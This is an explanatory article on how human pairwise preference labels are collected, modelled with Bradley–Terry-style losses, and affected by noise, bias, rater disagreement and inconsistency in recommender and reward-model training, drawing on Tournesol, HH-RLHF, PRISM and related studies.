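# Noise and bias in human pairwise preference labels for training recommender and reward models

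## What a pairwise preference label is and how models learn from it

A pairwise preference label records which of two items a person chose in answer to a stated question, such as which of two chatbot answers is more helpful or which of two videos more people should see. Engineers collect these labels in large numbers and train models on them. In a recommender system, the software that decides which videos, posts or products a user sees, the labels help set the ranking. Chatbot developers use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then use the scores to train another model or to select the best of its outputs.

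The people who give the labels (raters) make mistakes, and a model trained on their choices learns from those mistakes too. How much harm a mistake does depends on how a choice becomes a number, so it helps to follow a label from the rater's screen to the model.

### Two answers and two videos

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and two answers appear side by side. Answer A is four lines long and correct. Answer B is a page long and recommends hot water, which shrinks wool. The rater reads both and clicks on A. The developer receives the prompt, the two answers and a record that the rater chose A. The record does not include preference strength, which is how much better the rater found A.

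Some datasets give people more than two options. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, people wrote their own prompts, read replies from two models, and could pick a winner, call a tie or reject both. The lab codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and either a loss or a "both bad" vote as 0.

The reward model is a neural network that reads the prompt with one answer and outputs a single number. Early in training, it might score A at 0.2 and B at 0.9. That order contradicts the rater's click, so the training software adjusts the network's weights to raise A's score relative to B's. After many thousands of adjustments, the network can score answers that no rater has seen.

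For videos, the best-documented example is Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos. In the interface described by Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021, *Tournesol*), a contributor picks two videos and drags a slider towards the better one. By default, the only question is which video "should be largely recommended". Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022, *Tournesol*) explain that contributors should put themselves in the position of the recommendation algorithm, which has room for only a few videos. This differs from asking which video they enjoyed more.

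Contributors can also make judgements on nine optional criteria, including "reliable and not misleading", "layman-friendly" and "entertaining and relaxing". The 2021 interface let them rate their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 3. The platform publishes a definition of every criterion, but the 2021 paper warns researchers not to expect contributors to read the definitions thoroughly. Most people will rely on the name, so two contributors moving the same slider may interpret the criterion slightly differently.

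Tournesol stores each judgement as a contributor, two videos, a criterion and a slider position. If the contributor compares the same pair again, only the latest answer counts. Tournesol computes an individual score for each video a contributor has compared, then combines these scores across contributors into a global score for the video. Someone who compares only excellent videos produces scores on a different scale from someone who compares only bad ones, so the software first rescales contributors' scores against each other, using videos they have in common. It then shifts the zero point so that an unrated video falls in the bottom 15%, because contributors mostly choose videos they think well of. Finally, it takes a variant of the median across contributors, limiting how far any one person can move it, and compresses the result into a range from −100 to 100. Tournesol uses the global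 scores to choose recommendations, which its browser extension places on the user's YouTube home page. The extension also invites users to compare the videos they have just watched.

By August 2023 the platform had collected over 137,000 comparisons from more than 7,000 contributors, covering over 27,000 videos, and it was gaining more than 2,000 comparisons a week. If that pace had continued, the total would now be above 450,000, but this is an extrapolation.

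### Why designers ask for comparisons

Asking raters to score one item at a time out of ten is simpler than asking them to compare two, but raters use the scale differently. Suppose a strict rater gives two videos 6 and 4, and a generous rater gives two others 9 and 8. Pooling the scores puts the strict rater's favourite below both of the generous rater's videos, perhaps only because the first rater is strict. Hoang and colleagues worried that reviewers of mathematics videos might be so rigorous that the videos would look less reliable than those on other topics. Comparisons largely remove this problem because a strict rater is strict about both items.

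Ratings also bunch at the top. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Benefits of Diversity* that if fifty videos all have the maximum mark, the ratings give a recommender no basis for choosing which to show first. Comparisons take more effort, however, because the rater has to keep two items in mind, which is hard with long videos. Most of the published studies that Fageot and colleagues review still favour comparisons.

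Their own simulations suggest collecting both ratings and comparisons. When the two cost the same and every item mattered equally, ratings alone, comparisons alone and a mixture recovered the true scores about equally well, though comparisons did slightly better. The mixture did best when the top items mattered most and the software used cheap ratings to decide which pairs were worth comparing. In one set of runs, a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating. At the largest budget, the correlation with the true scores, weighted towards the top items, was around 0.6 for either method alone and over 0.9 for the mixture. These results are decent evidence about how to spend a labelling budget but weak evidence about ratings from real people, because the simulated ratings all share one neutral point and so leave out differences between strict and generous raters.

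Sliders bring back some of the problem that people use rating scales differently. Hoang and colleagues show two Tournesol contributors who judged similar videos. One stayed close to the middle of the slider and the other used the ends, which the paper attributes more to rating style than to a real difference of opinion. A simple choice between two items avoids this problem but doesn't record the strength of the preference.

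### From choices to scores

To learn from a choice, a model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Chess ratings rest on the same idea. If items A and B have scores sA and sB, the chance that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. If A's score is 1 higher, exp(−1) is 0.368, so the chance of choosing A is 1/1.368, or 73%, which is odds of about 2.7 to 1. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) presents the formula alongside its main alternative, Thurstone's model, in which each item's perceived quality varies along a bell curve. The two models produce very similar predictions.

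Training applies the formula in reverse. The choices are known, and the software looks for scores that make them probable. It does this by minimising a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. For a reward model the loss on one label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + exp(−(s_chosen − s_rejected)))

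| Score gap (A minus B) | Chance of choosing A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each label pushes the gap towards the rater's choice, with a force equal to one minus the probability the model gave that choice. At a gap of 1, a label for A pushes the gap up by 0.27 and a label for B pushes it down by 0.73. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1. So the model learns how far apart two items are from how often raters disagree about them. If all 100 chose A, the gap would keep growing without limit. This is one reason Tournesol's scoring includes a term that pulls scores towards zero.

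By the same arithmetic, mistakes on easy pairs have a large effect on training. At a score gap of 3, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.95 for a misclick and 0.05 for a correct label, so it takes about twenty correct labels to offset one misclick.

The basic Bradley–Terry model keeps a separate score for each item, so it cannot score an item that nobody has compared. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to compute the score from the item's features, such as the words of an answer or the channel that posted a video. A reward model is a large model that computes scores this way.

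When a model scores items by their features, even an accurate label can lower the score of the item it favours. Suppose the model describes each item by two numbers, with A at (1, 0) and B at (2, 0), and computes a score by multiplying each number by its own weight and adding the results. If the first weight is 1, A scores 1 and B scores 2. If a rater then chooses A, the model can only close the gap by shrinking the first weight, perhaps to 0.5, so that A scores 0.5 and B scores 1. A is now closer to B, but its own score has fallen, including relative to an item at (0, 1) that was not in the comparison. The plain model, which has no features, never does this, but most deployed systems that learn from comparisons are not guaranteed to avoid it.

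### What the formula takes for granted

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each item has a single score for all raters. If 73% of raters always choose short answers and 27% always choose long ones, their labels would look the same as those from a population in which everyone mildly prefers short answers and chooses the long one by mistake 27% of the time. The model would fit the same score gap of 1 to both. Tournesol partly avoids this problem by computing scores for each contributor before combining them. A standard reward model takes only the prompt and the answer as input, so it gives the same score whoever is asking.

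The model also assumes that errors are independent. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) states this assumption explicitly, treating comparisons of different pairs as independent and repeated comparisons of the same pair like tosses of the same weighted coin. Under that assumption, each of a hundred labels is a separate piece of evidence. If they all come from one person with one mistaken belief, they provide far less evidence, but the loss function adds them up in the same way.

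The last assumption is that context has no effect. In *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023), each comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores, not on which answer was on the left or what the rater watched beforehand. This also links the results for different pairs. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C 88% of the time. If raters choose A over C only 73% of the time, no set of scores will fit all three results.

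### The middle of the slider

Tournesol's slider lets contributors express more than its 2021 model could learn from. The model converted the slider position into a number r, from −1 at one end to 1 at the other, and used the loss ln(1 + exp(−r × gap)). (The paper omits the minus sign, evidently by mistake.) A contributor who watches two videos and sets the slider in the middle has judged that they deserve similar scores. But r is then 0 and the loss is ln 2 whatever the gap, so the answer cannot change any score. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this has the same effect as not answering.

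The defect also occurs away from the exact centre. When r is 0.1, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. A faint preference therefore counts as weak evidence for a large gap, when it should be evidence for a small one.

The generalised Bradley–Terry models of Fageot and colleagues fix this problem. The designer chooses how answers would be distributed if two items were equally good, using any symmetric distribution f(r) whose tails are not too heavy. The probability of an answer r is then proportional to f(r) × exp(r × gap). Tournesol uses a flat distribution, in which every slider position is equally likely for equal items. The average slider position is then 0 for a gap of 0, about 0.31 for a gap of 1, and about 0.67 for a gap of 3. A new answer widens the gap if it lies beyond the average for the current gap, and narrows it if it falls short. A middle answer therefore pulls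 the two scores together, as does a mild vote for A if the earlier answers implied a strong one. The chance that the slider lands on A's side is still the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, which is 73% at a gap of 1.

Tournesol's current slider has 21 positions, from −10 to 10. In simulations by Fageot and colleagues, finer steps gave more accurate scores, but the gains shrank as the error approached that of a continuous slider. Tournesol chose 21 positions as a compromise between precision and ease of use. The simulated answers came from the same family of models that then scored them, so the simulations are weak evidence of how accurate the scores would be for contributors who mostly choose positions near the middle or the ends.

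### Noise, bias and disagreement

So far, "better" has meant whatever made raters choose as they did. Designers usually want labels to measure something more specific, such as which answer is more accurate or which video deserves wide recommendation. This is the target. Labels can differ from the target because of noise or bias.

Noise is error that varies from judgement to judgement and averages out over many labels. A rater who finds two answers nearly equal might choose A on Monday and B on Thursday. For an evenly matched pair, the share of labels choosing A will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points with 100 independent labels, and by about half a point with 10,000.

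Bias is error that leans in one direction across many judgements, so it does not average out. Suppose raters are meant to judge accuracy but also favour length, which adds 0.5 to the perceived score of the longer of two equally accurate answers. The longer answer will win 62% of the time instead of the correct 50%, and collecting more labels will only bring the measured rate closer to 62%.

Disagreement is a difference between labels that reflects a real difference in what raters want or value. One Tournesol contributor may think YouTube should show people more about climate policy, while another thinks it should teach them more mathematics. Neither has made a mistake, and their labels would still differ if they were asked again.

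We can't tell from the labels alone which of these is at work, because that depends on what the labels are meant to measure. Suppose a contributor prefers a comedy sketch to a lecture on vaccines. The label is correct if it is meant to measure what that person would enjoy this evening. But if it is meant to measure what millions of people ought to see, the contributor may have answered the wrong question, and if many contributors do the same, the result is bias. Similarly, if one rater picks a chatbot's brief answer and another picks the detailed one, a developer building a personal assistant has learned something about two users, but a developer who wants to know which answer is factually correct has at least one wrong label.

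## How often people agree with each other and with themselves

A developer cannot tell from a single label whether it reflects noise, bias or disagreement, but repeated judgements narrow the possibilities. The developer can show the same pair to a second rater, or ask the first rater again a few days later.

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same item. If two people judge 100 pairs of chatbot answers and pick the same answer in 63, their agreement is 63%. They would agree on about 50% by tossing coins, so 63% is only about 13 percentage points above chance. If raters can also call a tie, random answers match less often (a third of the time if raters use all three options equally), so agreement figures from studies with and without ties are not directly comparable.

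### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect match:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each kept using the options in the same proportions but ignored the items. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had experts compare pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time. With chance at 50%, kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.428, which matches the published figure. (Strictly, that figure is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.)

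Kappa can mislead when one option dominates. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use remembered preferences, had two annotators check 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. But two people accepting pairs at those rates would also be expected to agree 99.5% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0. Neither number shows whether the annotators would recognise a bad pair, because they rejected only one between them.

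Preference labels can have the same problem, depending on how the analyst codes them. Suppose two raters each prefer a new chatbot to an old one in 90% of pairs, and agree on 85% of pairs. If the analyst codes each choice as "new" or "old", chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.17. If the interface puts the answers in random positions and the analyst codes the same choices as "left" or "right", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70.

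Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing judgements, and on a five-point scale it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. It is also lower when most labels fall in one category, as *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) explains for its own yes-or-no ratings.

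### From agreement to accuracy

The best-known agreement figure for reward-model data comes from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot replies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the crowdworkers' labels with those of Anthropic researchers on about 320 examples. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time. The dataset excludes choices that crowdworkers marked as the weakest preference, so it should contain fewer close calls than the raw judgements. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor, but they suspected that the 320 examples were unrepresentative, because their reward model also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

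Agreement can be converted into accuracy under some strong assumptions. Suppose each pair has one correct answer, and two raters find it independently, each with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two raters make mistakes independently and at the same rate, 63% agreement means that each labels a pair correctly with probability p = (1 + √(2 × 0.63 − 1)) / 2, or about 0.755. The flip rate is then about 24.5%, well below the 37% of pairs on which the raters disagree, because a mistake by either rater alone causes a disagreement.

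| Agreement | Implied accuracy of each rater | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 56.1% | 67.5% | 45.5% | 10.6% |
| 63% | 75.5% | 57.0% | 6.0% |
| 71.4% | 82.7% | 68.4% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 88.7% | 78.7% | 1.3% |

The HH-RLHF calculation assumes that researchers and crowdworkers are equally accurate. The crowdworkers would be right only 63% of the time if the researchers were always right, and about 66% of the time if the researchers were right 90% of the time.

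The formula also treats every pair as equally hard. If instead 26% of pairs are so obvious that everyone gets them right, and raters guess at random on the rest, agreement is still 63%, but average accuracy is 63% rather than 75.5%. If raters are independent, equally skilled and no worse than chance on any pair, 63% agreement means their average accuracy is between 63% and 75.5%.

Raters who share a bias can agree completely and still be wrong. For example, two raters who always choose the longer answer agree on every pair, however often the longer answer is wrong.

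The inference also fails when raters want different things. In the earlier example, some people always choose short answers and others always choose long ones. If they split 75.5% to 24.5%, two people picked at random will agree 63% of the time. The formula converts this to a flip rate of 24.5%, but the true flip rate is zero if the target is what each person wants. If the population were split evenly, agreement would be 50%, the same as if everyone chose at random.

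When the correct answer is known, researchers can check labels directly instead of inferring their accuracy from agreement. In *IMDB-WIKI-SbS* (Pavlichenko and Ustalov, 2021), 4,091 crowdworkers compared the ages of people in 250,249 pairs of photographs. Only one worker saw each pair, so researchers can't calculate agreement, but they can check each choice against the recorded ages. They have no similar record of which video deserves to be widely recommended.

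### Agreement in other datasets

Agreement on HH-RLHF appears to be at the low end. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 new participants to judge 20 HH-RLHF pairs each, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If the original labels are right 75.5% of the time, the new participants were right about 62% of the time. The gap between 56.1% and 63% is weak evidence that labels have become less reliable, since the people and the pairs were both different.

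OpenAI's raters agreed with each other more often than Anthropic's did in the study from the same year. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the contractors who labelled the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. OpenAI had selected its contractors with a screening test. Anthropic had spot-checked its crowdworkers' writing but did not filter them by label quality. Screening may explain some of the difference, but the prompts and interfaces also differed.

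More recent figures cover a similar range. For *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, people compared 300 pairs of answers with ties allowed and agreed nearly 80% of the time, compared with the usual 60% to 75%. AI models that labelled the same pairs agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but this may reflect shared biases rather than greater accuracy.

Lv and colleagues had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of reports, drawing from a pool of 16 experts with at least a master's degree. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. The researchers had removed weak reports and kept the two best for each question, so the pairs were unusually close in quality. The same experts would presumably have agreed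 more often on an ordinary mixture of good and bad reports, so low agreement can come from hard pairs as well as careless raters.

*SHARD* (2026), a paper on a method for training safer chatbots, reports a kappa of 0.48 for helpfulness in a smaller test of 50 pairs, each judged by three crowdworkers. All three gave different answers on only one pair, but this is limited evidence of agreement. All three can differ only if one picks A, one picks B and one calls a tie, and even people answering at random would do that on just 22% of pairs.

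*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) measured how well outsiders can judge a user's dialogue with a recommender. Agreement on the user's satisfaction was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of one rater's satisfaction score was 0.30, while the reliability of several raters' average was 0.69. The standard formula for averaging independent errors predicts that increase with about five raters. Ratings of how human the recommender seemed were less reliable, at 0.12 for one rater and 0.41 for the average.

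Averages become very stable with enough judgements. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The reliability between halves was 0.966 for unlabelled adverts and 0.975 for labelled ones. A similar crowd would probably produce much the same averages. However, any bias that affects the whole crowd appears in both halves, so it does not lower these figures.

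### Asking the same person again

Test–retest agreement measures how often people repeat their own earlier choices, so differences between people don't affect it. If everyone wanted the same thing and differed only through noise, two people would agree with each other about as often as one person agrees with themselves. If people agree with themselves much more often than with each other, they must differ in some lasting way.

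*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, provides one of the few direct measurements of how often people agree with themselves when labelling reward-model data. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where only one answer drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

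By the accuracy formula, a 68% rate of agreement between a person's two choices means they express their usual preference 80% of the time. The pairs should have been fairly easy, because the researchers had picked the 15 with the largest relevant differences from each participant's 100 candidates. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 11 percentage points either way even if all the comparisons were independent, and they are not fully independent because they come from only ten people.

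Participants also rated how much better their chosen answer was. They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%). It makes sense that people would repeat stronger preferences more often, but a gap of 15 points could easily arise by chance in a sample this size. The researchers still tested their reward model only on the "much better" choices. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports a related result from a study in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should have priority. Most participants gave the same answer every time on uncontroversial pairs.

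Annotators can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two chatbot answers were. Alpha between annotators was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Individual annotators gave highly stable ratings when they saw a pair again after a long delay with the answers in reverse order, so they seem to have applied different standards consistently. These were similarity ratings, and preferences may behave differently.

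A rater can consistently apply the wrong standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both could score perfectly on a retest, although at least one is answering a different question from the one the developer intended. A rater who always favours the longer answer would also score perfectly. Test–retest agreement therefore measures noise but doesn't detect bias that stays the same between sessions. It can also miss some of the noise if raters remember their earlier choices.

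Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (19.9%). Among the cases with a difference of at least 15 points, 44 involved identical exchanges, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Because the 44 cases were selected for their large differences, they show how large inconsistencies can get but not how common they are. Unstable scores also don't always mean unstable choices, since someone who scores everything 20 points lower one day can still prefer the same reply.

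### Labels that software flags as noise

Asking people again is expensive, so some researchers estimate noise from the existing labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that uses a trained classifier's predictions to find labels that look improbable.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
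|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues call the last column an estimated noise ratio, but they describe the flagged samples only as "potentially" noisy. A flag means the label conflicts with the classifier's prediction. The rater or the classifier may have made a mistake, or the rater may hold an unusual opinion.

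The figures for HH-RLHF and SHP may count some correct labels as errors. These datasets record which of two answers won, but each sample in this analysis is a prompt with only one answer. A good answer that lost to an even better one is labeled "rejected". Given only the losing answer, a classifier may predict that it won, and Cleanlab will then flag the correct label. HelpSteer's raters scored each answer separately, so its labels suit the test better.

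The SHP figure is also hard to believe if taken literally. If 47.77% of its labels were independent errors, two raters would agree 50.1% of the time, which is almost exactly chance. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the 37% disagreement between researchers and crowdworkers, but this doesn't confirm it, because the first number counts labels that differ from a classifier's predictions and the second compares two groups of people.

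A low figure doesn't prove that the labels are correct either, because a classifier can learn to predict consistent errors. Wu reports that correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug months after release by inspecting the data by hand.

### The magic barrier

Recommender researchers have long measured inconsistency by asking users to rate the same items again. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people rated the same films three times in different orders. If users contradict themselves, even a perfect recommender will sometimes mispredict their ratings. Researchers call this limit on accuracy the magic barrier.

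Suppose someone gives a film trailer 3, 4, 4, 3 and 4 stars on five occasions. The best single prediction is the average, 3.6, and it still misses by about 0.49 stars. (This is the root-mean-square error, found by squaring the misses, averaging them and taking the square root.) The magic barrier extends the calculation to all users and items:

magic barrier = √(average variance of each user's repeated ratings of the same item)

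Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, measured the magic barrier by having 67 people rate five trailers five times each on a five-star scale. They included five other trailers to make earlier answers harder to remember. The rating changed at least once in 213 of the 335 combinations of person and trailer. Using only those 213 combinations, Jasberg and Sizov put the barrier at about 0.73 stars. Including the other 122, in which the rating never changed, would lower it to about 0.58.

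They then estimated a barrier for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ended in 2009. The winning entry had an error of 0.857 stars and the estimated barrier was 0.669, which would leave room to cut the error by about a fifth. But the estimate assumes that Netflix customers were as inconsistent in rating films as 67 people were in rating trailers, so it is closer to an educated guess than a measurement.

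The barrier also makes good recommenders hard to rank. Jasberg and Sizov scored three recommenders against each round of ratings from the same people, and the best possible one did not always come first. Near the barrier, a small improvement in a published score may be due to chance.

Pairwise labels have a similar limit, but agreement between raters is a poor estimate of it. Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% agreement as a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on their labels. But their models predict the majority vote of three experts, which is more reliable than one expert's choice. Experts who were each independently right 82.7% of the time would agree with each other 71.4% of the time, but their majority vote would be right 92% of the time, and a perfect model would match it that often. The limit would be as low as 71.4% only if the experts always agreed on some pairs and chose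 at random on the rest. Their best model reached 65.7%, so it may be anywhere from 6 to 26 points short of the limit.

Bai and colleagues' largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' labels from HH-RLHF, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This is possible because training on many labels averages out some of the noise in each.

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports 1,444 cases in which a member of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, rated the same film twice, typically three years apart. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.86 and put a member's films in the same order 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this level of agreement a reference and "not a ceiling", because a good forecast of someone's lasting taste can match a new rating better than one noisy rating from years ago.

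### Are comparisons more stable than ratings?

In the same MovieLens data, members repeated their exact rating only 49% of the time. Ratings look much steadier when we count the order they imply instead of exact matches. Someone who changes their ratings of two films from 4 and 2 stars to 5 and 3 would still choose the same film. A fair test of ratings against comparisons would ask the same people to rate and compare the same items on two occasions, then count how often the order reverses under each method.

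In *Comparisons Instead of Ratings*, Jones, Brun and Boyer (2011) made stability over time a central concern for recommenders and proposed that users compare items instead of rating them. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), 600 crowdworkers judged the same ten paintings by giving one to five stars, by assigning any positive whole number, and by comparing all 45 pairs. This design shows how a person's rankings differ between methods, but measuring test–retest agreement would require a second round.

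In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) compared, mainly by simulation, two ways to label qualities such as how toxic an online comment is. In one, several simulated raters labelled each comment toxic or not, and the majority decided. In the other, raters compared comments in pairs, and software turned the results into scores with Elo, the chess rating system. Pairwise comparisons gave more accurate classifications under most conditions in which raters' judgements were subjective, and were less affected by spam.

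Majority voting often made bias worse, and comparisons did not remove it. Suppose 60% of raters would call a harmless comment toxic because it mentions a particular group. A majority of eleven randomly chosen raters will call it toxic 75% of the time. A comparison score avoids this increase because it does not force each comment into one of two categories.

Part of the advantage of comparisons comes from the simulation's assumption that each rater has a personal threshold for calling something toxic. These thresholds add variation to the yes-or-no labels but don't affect comparisons. The assumption is reasonable because real raters probably have such thresholds, but the result depends on how much they vary. The simulation also measures errors in the final classification, not whether a person would make the same choice again a week later.

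## Why the same person gives different answers

A rater may answer the same comparison differently because the two items are so close that either choice is reasonable. The rater may also misclick, get tired or skim a long answer. A vague question may lead the rater to apply different standards at different times. Some raters form a preference only when asked for one.

### Five simulated errors

Some of these errors are easy to simulate. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defined a set that researchers still use. For example, *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a method for personalising robots against it. In B-Pref, software learns to control simulated robots from comparisons of short clips of their movement. Every clip has a known true score, and each simulated rater chooses perfectly except for one kind of error.

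| Simulated rater | How it answers | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Usually picks the better clip, but less reliably when the scores are close | Wavering between similar items |
| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time, however large the gap | Misclicking or misreading |
| Myopic | Gives most weight to the end of the clip | Judging a long video by its last few minutes |
| Equal | Calls a tie when the scores are close | Seeing no real difference |
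| Skip | Gives no answer when both clips score badly | Rejecting both answers |

The stochastic rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with one extra number, β, which sets how reliably the rater picks the higher score:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (sA − sB)))

The rater chooses between the clips at random when β is 0 and always picks the better clip when β is very large. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary model, and doubling β has the same effect as doubling every score gap. The myopic rater gives each moment 10% less weight than the one after it, so a moment ten steps before the end has about a third of the weight of the last.

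Raters who call a tie or skip a pair are answering honestly, and their answers become errors only if the interface forces a choice. In experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues got better results from raters who could call ties or skip than from perfect raters who always had to choose.

All five simulated raters have a fixed score for each clip and know what the question means. Real raters often don't.

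### Close pairs and lapses of attention

The stochastic and mistaken raters would produce different results in a retest. At β = 1, the stochastic rater repeats 50% of choices between equal items, 61% at a gap of 1 and 91% at a gap of 3. The mistaken rater repeats 82% at any gap above zero. So if people keep reversing choices that should be easy, the closeness of the items can't be the only cause.

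In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their "slightly better" choices about as often as the stochastic rater would at a gap of 0.9. They repeated their "much better" choices at a rate that fits a gap of only 1.7, at which the rater would pick the other answer about 15% of the time. Participants may have used "much better" loosely, or made errors on easy pairs when their attention lapsed. Some may also have switched to "about the same" rather than reversing their choice, which the count seems to treat as a failure to repeat.

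Researchers usually check for inattention with questions that have an obvious answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators rated the similarity of pairs of answers, some of which were identical. They gave the identical pairs the maximum score in 31 of 32 cases, and they were also very consistent with themselves. This suggests that attentive people can give stable ratings, at least when they judge similarity.

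Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention explains only a small part of the inconsistency they found in PRISM. Of the 44 cases with clearly different scores for an identical exchange, they attribute four (9%) to measurement failures such as careless reading. In one of these, a person scored a reply that merely repeated the prompt at 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. They add that inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks. But passing a check shows only that someone was reading at that moment, which is weak evidence that they read the fifteenth conversation carefully.

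They also report that the median participant was inconsistent on 56% of near-identical exchanges, which would mean the problem goes well beyond a few careless people. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. Either a few people with many consistent repeats lower the overall rate, or the median leaves out people who were never inconsistent.

### When the question has two readings

Suppose a van in a computer game loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. On one path, the van collects several coins but moves away from the destination. On the other, it collects none but heads straight there. The first path has earned more points so far, but the second shows better decisions. Someone asked which path they prefer could reasonably pick either.

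Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a game like this to test how much an interface can push people towards one reading. They taught every participant how the points worked, which let the researchers calculate which path was better by either standard. They then changed the display, the training or the question. The table shows the share of choices that matched each standard.

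| What changed | Standard | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display showed each path's result on the standard | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Quality of decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training in the standard | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Quality of decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in one game, choices in another | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Quality of decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% |
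| Wording of the question only | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Quality of decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the figures had a large effect even though nobody told participants to use them. It is impractical as a remedy because it requires the true scores, and a developer who already knew those would not need raters.

Training also had a large effect, but the trained groups answered a different question. After practising with feedback, one group had to say "which path has the highest score so far", while the control group had to say which path they preferred. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of training from the effect of wording, and it partly measures how well people follow an instruction.

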